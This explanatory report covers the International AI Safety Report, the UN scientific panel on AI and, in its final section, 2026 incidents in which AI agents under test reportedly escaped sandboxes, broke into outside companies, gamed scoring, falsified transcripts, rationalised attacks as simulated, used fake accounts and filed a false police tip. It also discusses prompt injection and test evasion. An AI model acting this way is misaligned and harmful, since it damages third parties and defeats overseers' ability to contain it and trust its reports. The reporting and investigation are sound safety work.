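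More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Outside specialists read the early drafts. Companies, civil society groups, senior scientists and an Expert Advisory Panel then commented on a full draft, and the writers decided what to change.

About 30 governments, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations each nominate one member of the advisory panel. According to the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report* page in July 2025, Canada had nominated its chief science adviser, China a professor from its Academy of Sciences, Japan the chief technology officer of Sony, and the United States a lawyer from the Commerce Department. If the panel cannot agree, Bengio decides, and members who still object can have their views noted in a footnote or appendix. A government therefore cannot block a sentence it disputes, whereas every government must consent to every line of the IPCC's summary.

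This procedure is much faster than the IPCC's. The interim edition appeared six months after the Bletchley summit.

| Edition | Published | Experts involved | Who nominated advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 75 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN |
| First full report | January 2025 | About 100 | 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN |
| Second full report | February 2026 | More than 100 | 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN |

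The team also published two short updates between the full reports, because too much had changed to wait a year. It narrowed the 2026 report to risks that arise at the frontier and dropped topics such as bias, privacy and copyright, partly to avoid duplicating the work of the UN panel, which Bengio co-chairs.

The drawback is that much depends on one person's judgement. Bengio has warned publicly that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, has called such fears "complete B.S." The senior advisers to the 2026 edition include people on different sides, but they have no vote. Geoffrey Hinton shares Bengio's fears, while Arvind Narayanan of Princeton has argued that AI is a normal technology that will spread gradually.

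### What the 2026 edition found

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use. Many tests rely on multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer through shortcuts. In one study the report cites, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests.

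Since the previous edition, it had also become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. A developer could therefore miss a dangerous ability. This is a problem for nearly every safety framework, because companies usually test a model to decide which safeguards it needs.

Safeguards were improving but still failed often. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page. Developers reported that these attacks succeeded less often against models from August 2025 than against models from May 2024, but attackers given ten attempts still succeeded fairly often. One project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks that made leading models break their companies' rules. Users could also sometimes get harmful help by splitting a request into innocent-looking steps.

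Companies can partly compensate for the weaknesses of individual safeguards by combining safety training with filters and monitoring, so that one may catch what another misses. This works less well for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards.

The International AI Safety Report considers safety frameworks the most detailed voluntary risk management in use, but it found little outside evidence on whether companies follow them. Most frameworks also lack the explicit numerical limits on risk that aviation and nuclear power use. The frameworks had still influenced some decisions. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.

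The evidence for these findings is uneven. Researchers have solid data on some present harms, such as those from AI-made media, but for future risks they rely more on laboratory experiments, modelling and theory. The International AI Safety Report must explain where experts disagree and why. On employment, for example, it reports that some economists expect new jobs to make up for lost ones, while others expect much lower employment and wages.

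The International AI Safety Report's summary treats a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration in AI development before 2030 as all plausible, and the main text illustrates the range with four scenarios from the OECD. This represents the disagreement fairly, but the summary doesn't give a probability for any of the three. Something like the IPCC's likelihood scale would be more helpful to a minister who has to plan for one of them.

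### The evidence dilemma

Governments often have to choose between acting before the evidence is firm and waiting until it may be too late to act. The International AI Safety Report popularized the term "evidence dilemma" for this choice.

Waiting for firm evidence of a danger is risky because the first such evidence may be the harm itself. Major laws then take years to write, while the best models improve noticeably from month to month. Some mistakes are also irreversible. If researchers discover that an open-weight model can help someone build a weapon, its developer cannot recall the copies already downloaded.

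Acting early is risky because a government may regulate the wrong thing. For example, the training-compute thresholds in several laws may miss models that improve by using more computing power while they answer. An ineffective rule can burden companies and falsely reassure the public, and it may be hard to remove once regulators have built their work around it.

A government needs to know how well safeguards work as well as how likely a danger is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a danger would cause harm of 50 if it is real, and a precaution costing 2 would prevent half of that harm. If *p* is the chance that the danger is real, the precaution prevents 25*p* of harm on average, so it is worth taking when *p* is above 8%. If it would prevent only a tenth of the harm, it prevents 5*p* on average, and *p* has to be above 40%. The 2026 edition found little evidence on how well safeguards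 work outside the laboratory.

The calculation also assumes that the government has to decide now. If better evidence will arrive soon and a delay does little harm, it may be right to wait. But both sides can use this argument, since people who disagree about *p* will also disagree about how much time is left.

Governments can partly escape the dilemma with measures that produce evidence, such as incident reports, disclosure rules and protection for whistleblowers. These are fairly cheap and remain useful even if the danger turns out to be small. The frontier AI laws in California and New York consist mostly of such measures, although the International AI Safety Report described rules of this kind as too new to judge.

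### Support, influence and limits

Twenty-nine countries, including China, India, Japan, France, Germany and the UK, nominated advisers for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The United States had backed the first edition but not this one. Bengio said US officials commented on drafts and then declined to sign the final version. The Commerce Department, which had been named in the 2025 edition, did not explain why.

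The US decision probably had little effect on the report's content. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard and MIT still helped to write the report, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it. But the US government, which has the most power over frontier developers, has not committed itself to the findings. Even the support of the other 29 governments is weaker than approval of an IPCC summary, because the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent their views.

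It is hard to trace any particular policy to the report. The UK released the first full edition to inform the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, according to the UK Government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*. A commentator in the Taipei Times (2025) complained that "you had to squint" to find anything about safety in the summit's final statement, which was mostly about economic opportunity. The United States found even that statement too onerous. Lawmakers may well have read the report, but the main frontier AI laws have other known origins. California's law grew out of the governor's expert group, and the EU's AI Act was in force before the first full edition appeared.

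The report has had a clearer influence on how other experts describe the problem. In July 2026 the UN panel warned that governments which wait for clear evidence may lose the chance to use it, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). This is nearly the same dilemma that the report describes, but Bengio co-chairs the panel, so its warning is not independent confirmation.

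The report also has no secure future. The original rules provided for only two publications, both in 2024. The UK then agreed to keep providing the secretariat until governments found a long-term host for it, and Bengio stayed on as chair for 2025. When the 2026 edition came out, the secretariat was still at the UK's AI Security Institute, with help from Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montréal. The work could stop if a British government lost interest in it.

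The advisory panel represents far fewer countries than the IPCC because its seats went to those invited to the Bletchley Park summit. Only three of these countries, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, are in Africa. The International AI Safety Report acknowledges that more research is needed on how risks differ across Africa, Asia and Latin America.

The International AI Safety Report notes that leading companies have more capable models in-house than the public can use, and its writers cannot demand information from developers. Many of its sources on safeguards come from the developers. The report marks these references with an asterisk, so readers can at least see where to be careful.

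Even a yearly report goes out of date quickly. The 2026 edition used evidence published before December 2025, when AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. By December 2026, the leading models were often finishing tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

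## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

The International AI Safety Report depends on British support and on advisers from about 30 countries. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader base because the UN General Assembly, where 193 countries have a vote, created it in August 2025. The Assembly appointed 40 members in February 2026, who published their first report that July. Unlike at the IPCC, governments cannot edit what the panel writes, but they also have not agreed to any of it.

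### From the Global Digital Compact to resolution 79/325

In September 2024 a UN advisory body recommended a scientific panel on AI, similar to existing bodies on climate change and atomic radiation, and a regular policy dialogue that would draw on the panel's work. Governments promised both that month, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. They made the promise in the Global Digital Compact, a declaration on digital technology that left the panel's design for later. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, which began in January 2025.

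Governments disagreed most about how much control they should have over the panel. The Group of 77, a bloc of 134 developing countries that negotiated together with China, wanted a panel close to the IPCC's design, with a plenary of government representatives, a bureau that member states would elect, and independent scientists in the working groups (Group of 77, 2025). Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the bloc, recalls in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for governments to influence the experts.

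A country with few AI researchers might reasonably fear that independent experts would mostly study what worries rich countries. But a plenary would have let governments delay reports, as a few were already doing at the IPCC.

| Text | Who would sit on the panel | What governments would do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General, and an advisory committee of 40 | Elect the advisory committee |
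| May 2025 | 40 members chosen by an appointment committee of 20 | Choose half of the appointment committee, and hear from the panel twice a year in a plenary on AI |
| June 2025 | 40 members recommended by the Secretary-General | Appoint the members, and comment once a year |
| August 2025 (final) | 40 members recommended by the Secretary-General | Appoint the members, and comment up to twice a year |

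The details of the first three drafts come from CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, and *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. By June the developing countries had lost their plenary.

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025. According to the UN record, the United States called for a vote on another resolution that morning but not on this one.

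Negotiators strengthened the rules on conflicts of interest. The June draft, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), only encouraged candidates to disclose their conflicts. The final version, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires them to do so when nominated and throughout their service. But it does not require anyone to publish the disclosures or explain what happens when a member has a conflict.

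The resolution also contains no rules of procedure. Oweke calls it vague and says governments settled for it because they could not agree on anything more detailed. At the IPCC and its equivalent for biodiversity, a plenary of governments decides how experts prepare reports and handle conflicts of interest. The UN panel has no plenary, so its members must decide for themselves how to choose topics, review drafts and settle disagreements.

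### The vote on members and the US objection

At a UN Security Council debate in September 2025, the United States opposed all multilateral AI governance. On 12 February 2026 it requested a recorded vote on the panel's members. The General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, according to the UN (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

The US delegate, Lauren Lovelace, argued that the panel went well beyond what the UN is authorised and qualified to do, and that the UN should not dictate how countries govern AI. She said the United States would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and would work with like-minded countries instead. She also complained about the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members, as reported in the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on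 the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

The first of these objections does not apply to the panel, which cannot dictate anything and whose mandate rules out prescribing policy. The worry about authoritarian influence has some basis, since governments can nominate candidates, but no country may have more than two members. China and the United States each have two, and Russia has one.

Lovelace's complaint about the selection is harder to dismiss. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, more than 2,600 people applied and three UN bodies reviewed the applicants. The Assembly then voted on a single list of 40 names for 40 seats, so it could not choose between candidates.

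Ukraine objected only to the Russian member. The Ukrainian delegate said this member had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The British delegate urged the new members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

### Members, money and the military exclusion

The members serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. They elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. As UN "experts on mission", members promise not to take instructions from any government or other source.

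Oweke points out that four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology companies. None of the four is American, as the panel's two American members are a university professor and a retired professor. The limit of two members per nationality therefore does little to restrict the influence of American companies. The resolution also allows no more than two members from the same organisation, which at least stops one company from dominating. People from industry know things about frontier models that academics do not, but they may have to assess their own employers.

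The panel must publish one report each year that reviews existing research. It can also publish thematic briefs at any time, which Oweke says receive less scientific scrutiny. The first brief, published in September 2026, covered a security breach by AI agents, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

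The General Assembly gave the panel no new money and told the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources". Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, have contributed. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, although, according to Oweke, governments did not want the office to run it because UN agencies compete for mandates and donations.

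The resolution limits the panel to non-military AI, so the members left out autonomous weapons and the malicious use of chemical and biological technology where it concerns the military. They can study how a model might help a terrorist make a pathogen, but not how it might help a state's weapons programme.

### What the preliminary report says about governance

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The IPCC's Working Group I took more than four years to produce its last report. The panel's speed is useful in a field that changes every month, but its members left wider consultation with outside experts until after publication.

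The panel's main finding on governance is that frontier developers largely judge themselves, because they set their own danger thresholds and design most of the tests. Independent tests may require more access than companies now give. For example, one promising method looks for patterns inside a model that indicate whether it is being honest, but outsiders can use it on a closed model only if the developer lets them see the model's internal workings. The panel also wants evaluators to test the whole system that people use, including its tools and surroundings, because these also affect how an agent behaves.

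The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from company policies to laws, and found little evidence that they work. Some have no way to measure results, and others measure only inputs. The panel warns that governance risks becoming symbolic without better measurement. The chemical industry's experience with outside certification supports this warning.

The panel's members come from every region, so it also covers problems that a mostly Western group might miss. Models give unsafe answers more often in languages with little training data, so a safeguard that works in English may fail in those languages. In Tigrinya, which millions of people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Countries where such failures are most likely often have the least influence on AI governance, and 118 countries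 take no part in the major discussions about it.

The panel favours a mixture of hard law, such as binding legislation, and soft law, such as technical standards and voluntary commitments. But it does not specify which risks need binding rules, and its preference for a mixture is only a judgement because it found so little evidence on what works. It also calls a UN platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists "one promising option". This comes close to a recommendation, which the panel is not supposed to make, and it favours the UN, which hosts the panel.

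The members list several areas where they cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- **Productivity.** AI speeds up some individual tasks, but economists disagree about whether these gains will add up to faster growth.
- **Jobs.** Employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect.
- **Biological and chemical attacks.** AI is lowering the expertise needed to make a biological weapon, but nobody knows how far this raises the risk of a deliberate pandemic.
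- **The environment.** Companies do not measure or report energy, water and mineral use in a standard way.
- **Society.** Studies record particular harms at particular times, but not how millions of people's use of AI gradually changes a culture or a democracy.
- **Governance.** The panel can list the available instruments, but it cannot rank them by how well they work.

The gap on governance is the most inconvenient for governments, because ministers can learn from the report that company testing is not enough, but it doesn't help them judge whether Illinois-style audits or European recall powers would do more good.

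### Should governments be able to amend the findings?

In April 2025, while governments were still negotiating, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a compromise between the IPCC's method and full independence. A committee of 15 to 20 experts would write the annual report. A council of 40 governments, elected by the General Assembly for three-year terms, would then approve it by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. Any council member could add a dissenting footnote, and the council could change the wording if two-thirds of its members agreed.

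One proposal was for governments to approve the report, on the grounds that they would pay more attention to a report they had approved. It rejected the IPCC's consensus rule because a yearly report on a fast-moving technology could not wait for every government to agree. The experts' text would stand unless a large majority voted to change it.

A two-thirds majority of 40 is 27 votes, so any 14 governments could block a change. In Berlin in 2014, a few governments removed emissions figures from an IPCC summary. Under the two-thirds rule, they would have needed at least 27 votes to do this, or they could have accepted a footnote instead.

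The rule gives scientists much less protection against a large majority. The Group of 77 has 134 of the UN's 193 members, so a council with the same proportions would include about 28 of its countries, just enough to change the text if they all agreed. They would often disagree, and the council might have a different make-up. But Morse and colleagues explicitly let a two-thirds majority overrule the experts, whereas the IPCC's authors can refuse a change that would make a sentence scientifically wrong. A government council would need to give its experts the same power.

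Their plan was stricter about companies. It would have barred anyone currently working for industry or government from the expert committee and allowed up to three people with industry ties in each working group. The four UN panel members who work at US technology companies could not have joined that committee.

Others wanted a small panel of experts with less government involvement. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) welcomed the March draft's committee of 20 because it could keep up with innovation. AI Policy Lab (2025) also proposed a small panel, but with a scientific advisory board to oversee it and review its work. The final resolution is closest to this model but does not include the advisory board.

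Full independence was probably the better choice for a first report, since a government council might still have been arguing over the wording in July. A vote on the text probably would not have won over the United States either, because it objects to the UN being involved at all. The drawback is that no government has accepted the findings, and the report carries a disclaimer that they are not the official views of the UN or any government. The panel also has a greater need for good rules of its own, because nobody else has to approve its work.

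### Criticism of the panel's independence

A week after the report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the panel had not shown it was independent of industry or governments (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). They stressed that they had no evidence of improper influence, but objected that readers had no way to check.

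The panel has not published its members' individual declarations of interest, although members have to disclose their conflicts to the UN. The IPCC also keeps individual disclosures confidential, but it has a standing committee that reviews them. Tucker and colleagues rightly want the panel to have a similar committee, as well as rules on when a member must withdraw from a discussion. An employee of an AI company, for instance, should presumably not help to write about that company's safety tests.

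The report lists its donors but not how much they gave, whether they gave money or services, or on what conditions. The General Assembly had asked for contributions to be public "in the interest of full transparency". A list of names may satisfy the wording of that request, but readers can't use it to judge how much the panel depends on a particular donor.

Tucker and colleagues also want a firewall between the panel and its secretariat, because the UN office that coordinates the panel has its own policy aims. A partial firewall exists, since the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content and to the United Nations University on administration.

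The second criticism is that the report understates disagreement. The panel's mandate is to document both consensus and dispute, yet the text reflects a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full. The criticism is partly unfair, because the report does show conflicting evidence on jobs and growth, but it does not show which findings the members themselves disputed, how many objected or what counted as consensus. It also has no equivalent of the IPCC's likelihood scale. At the launch, Ressa called the risks already "too high", according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*. That is a judgement about acceptable risk, and readers cannot tell how many of the other 39 members share it.

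The third criticism is that the panel warns about developers' control of testing but relies on evidence from developers or organisations close to them. Tucker and colleagues give two examples: scores on standard tests, and the estimate that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. Neither is a very good example, because the evidence is not simply companies' claims about themselves. The panel took most of its test scores from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and it cites METR's work on task length.

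The panel relies mainly on companies' own documents to describe how those companies restrict dangerous models. It could hardly describe a company's policy without them, but it does not tell readers which references come from developers. It could do so, as the International AI Safety Report does with an asterisk.

Tucker and colleagues also object that the report puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk ahead of existing harms, which they think reflects the interests of the panel's best-known members. The report does discuss abuse images, mental health, discrimination and language at length, so the objection seems exaggerated. But the panel does not explain how it chose or ranked its topics, and doing so would help settle the matter.

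The critics themselves disclosed possible conflicts of interest. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that had recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received grants from the Omidyar Network. These ties do not invalidate the argument, and the article shows that disclosure can be easy.

The issue returned on 25 September 2026, when Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" after Byline Times investigated links between the panel and people who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. New rules do not seem to have followed. Whatever the merits of the allegations, the panel would be in a better position if it had published its members' interests before journalists looked for them.

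### The Geneva dialogue

The panel presented its report on 6 July 2026 at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same resolution created. The two-day meeting in Geneva had some 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

The United States took part at the working level, and its representative spoke about adoption, growth and liberty. The EU's representative stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence.

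Governments did not do much with the findings on company testing. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the meeting's co-chairs saw views converging:

- AI's promise for development, weighed against its risks
- The gaps in computing power, data and skills between countries
- Human rights, especially the protection of children
- The need for international cooperation

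None of these addresses who should set danger thresholds or test frontier models. The consultations before the meeting help explain why. Governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most others ranked safety first. That priority is sensible for a country without its own data centres or AI specialists, but it leaves few backers for the panel's most pointed findings.

Tanner and colleagues summarise a later discussion in which participants were cautiously positive. Several called the Geneva talks the first real opportunity for developing countries to shape global AI governance, and thought the panel had helped move the UN's discussions beyond capacity-building to safety. Others found the talks too abstract.

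The panel's next annual report will inform the next Dialogue, which takes place in New York on 3–4 May 2027, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Dialogue's co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must lead talks on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. An earlier draft of the resolution planned consultations on a separate AI governance resolution, but negotiators replaced that plan in July 2025, according to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*.

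Governments cannot change the panel's reports, but in the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027, they can decide whether the panel and the Dialogue should continue.

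## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and who investigated them

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By the end of September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had confirmed that their models had also entered outside organisations' systems during tests, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had disclosed a similar incident in its own tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Developers, the non-profit METR, AISI and the UN panel investigated these events, but their access to the evidence differed greatly.

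### The breach at Hugging Face

OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. It ran the test without some of the safeguards on its released products because they would have hidden the models' full ability. It relied on a sealed environment to contain the agents. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat, found one another on an improvised message board, and got onto the internet.

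According to OpenAI, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI began investigating after an internal alert on 19 July and traced the intrusion to its own models a day later. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, The Decoder reported.

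OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents accessing the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the same kind of test but advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, they discovered that agents had taken over an internal server. They shut the server down and resumed testing two days later. Nobody outside the company could have seen these signals, some of which OpenAI concedes could have triggered an earlier response.

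| Incident | When it happened | Who found it, and when | Notice and disclosure | Assessment by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI made the link on 20 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July | METR, 26 August; UN panel, 21 September |
| Three Anthropic incidents | From April | Anthropic, 24 July | Affected organisations, 27 July; public, 30 July | Anthropic signed an agreement with METR |
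| A fourth Anthropic incident | January | Anthropic, August | Public, 9 September, after notice to those affected | Covered by the same agreement |
| AISI's tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models | July | AISI, 28 July | Public, 4 August | AISI and Anthropic each published a study in October |

The other two developers were Meta and Google. In August, CNN reported the Meta case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). In September, The Indian Express reported the Google case in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

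### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three incidents. The prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed nothing, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and they might never have found out if Anthropic had not told them.

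In its first explanation, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its makers intend. It was also reassured that its newest model had stopped after identifying its target as real.

Six weeks later Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation. Its researchers had re-run the models from various points in the transcripts, changing the evidence the models saw. Mythos 5, which had released malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, mostly carried on when the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when they made this unmistakable. The newest model may have stopped by luck, since it continued its attack in most of the re-runs.

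Anthropic now blamed the models' biased reasoning, which led them to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and their recklessness in pursuing a task. It admitted that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. Its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. One of its new monitors would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

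In a simulated copy of one of the tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic doesn't know how far the improvement would carry over to real systems.

Anthropic's first search had also missed an incident from January, which the company found in August while collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Outsiders could not have done this search without the company's records, and they still have to take its result largely on trust. METR may be able to check part of it, because its agreement with Anthropic lets the company's staff share confidential information and gives METR eight weeks, which the two can extend.

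According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a new system blocks a model's attempts to escape from a test, ends the task and alerts a human. The company also set requirements for partners that test unreleased models without the usual safeguards, and added tests for biased reasoning and recklessness.

On 9 October, Anthropic reported more cases, in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, which the police called "unacceptable". The company considered the overall impact minimal but suspended live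 internet access for all its internal evaluations.

### What METR could examine at OpenAI

OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, work at its offices for six days. They received about 1,300 transcripts, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

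OpenAI (2026) said in July that the agents had attacked to get the answers to the test. METR corrected this account, concluding that they had attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. It also found that agents had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small. This is worrying for any future investigator, since transcripts were also Anthropic's main evidence.

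OpenAI chose the dates that METR could examine and excluded the earlier training incidents, the later intrusion into its own systems, its internal investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says it removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. There was so much material that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable.

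METR also admitted that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had affected its judgement calls about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied more data after METR pointed out gaps. But an investigator who needs an invitation to examine future incidents has a reason to soften its criticism.

### What the UK's testers found

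AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system on 28 July. It reviewed 122 runs of one challenge and found 10 in which an agent had acted without permission against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI (2026) says it caused no real-world harm.

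Unlike the developers, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and it accepted that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour. Moving tests from a company to a government institute does not make them safe, and the institute needs secure facilities as much as the company does.

AISI's later study gives independent support to Anthropic's revised view. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with invalid arguments that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5, but other companies' models showed similar results. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a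 model says it believes it is in a simulation.

AISI's most distinctive contribution is comparing models across companies, because a developer that studies only its own models cannot tell whether a fault is peculiar to them. AISI can also disagree with a developer in public. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic differ over whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise a test. AISI was investigating an incident in its own facilities and Anthropic was judging its own product, so both have interests to protect, and it helps that readers can compare the two studies.

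However, companies choose whether to give AISI access. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had done so.

### The UN panel's first thematic brief

The UN panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September, two months after OpenAI's disclosure and less than four weeks after METR's report. This was very fast for an international scientific body, although the brief was an "advance unedited version".

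The panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that researchers had long warned of three conditions for it: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together in a real system. The panel found that more capable agents may be better at finding loopholes and hiding their actions, and that OpenAI's success in stopping these agents does not guarantee that people will keep control of later ones.

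The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, and it warned against treating this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will remain controllable. That position is sensible, but the panel was less restrained in its press release, which says that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling". This conclusion is sweeping, even with the wider research that the panel cites alongside the incident.

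*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, is based on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and other research. The panel has no power to test a company's models, order changes or compel the company to hand over records, so its evidence was subject to the limits that OpenAI had set for METR. For example, the brief covers events from May, but METR did not examine that month's training incidents, so the panel had to rely largely on OpenAI's account of them.

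The panel added a view across companies and borders. It pointed out that an agent's failure can spread from one country to another, and that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. It described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle similar risks, but made no recommendations. A government without its own AI institute can use these points, which it would have struggled to extract from long technical reports by the companies involved.

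In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel treated a corporate failure mainly as a fault in the model. They argue that OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal without legitimate ways to reach it and enforced the rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They consider ordinary corporate liability a better remedy than more technical research. The panel did discuss liability, but noted that courts would face difficult questions about causation, reasonable care and losses too large for one firm to pay.

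OpenAI's missed warnings support the critics, but the panel acknowledged that the immediate lesson was about neglected basic cybersecurity. Anthropic's experiments also suggest that the model matters, since different models behaved very differently in the same simulated test. The two explanations are compatible, because a company that trains a reckless model and then fails to contain it is responsible for both.

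### The delays compared with legal deadlines

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the incidents quickly once they knew what had happened. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later. Anthropic took three days to notify the affected organisations and six to tell the public. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and from January 2027 New York and Illinois will give them 72 hours. The EU's code of practice allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

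Much longer delays came before anyone noticed the incidents. Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of its first three incidents and about seven months to find the one from January. Reporting deadlines don't shorten these delays because they start when a developer learns of an incident, so a company that never searches its transcripts has nothing to report. The reports also go to officials, so these laws would not have required OpenAI to warn Hugging Face.

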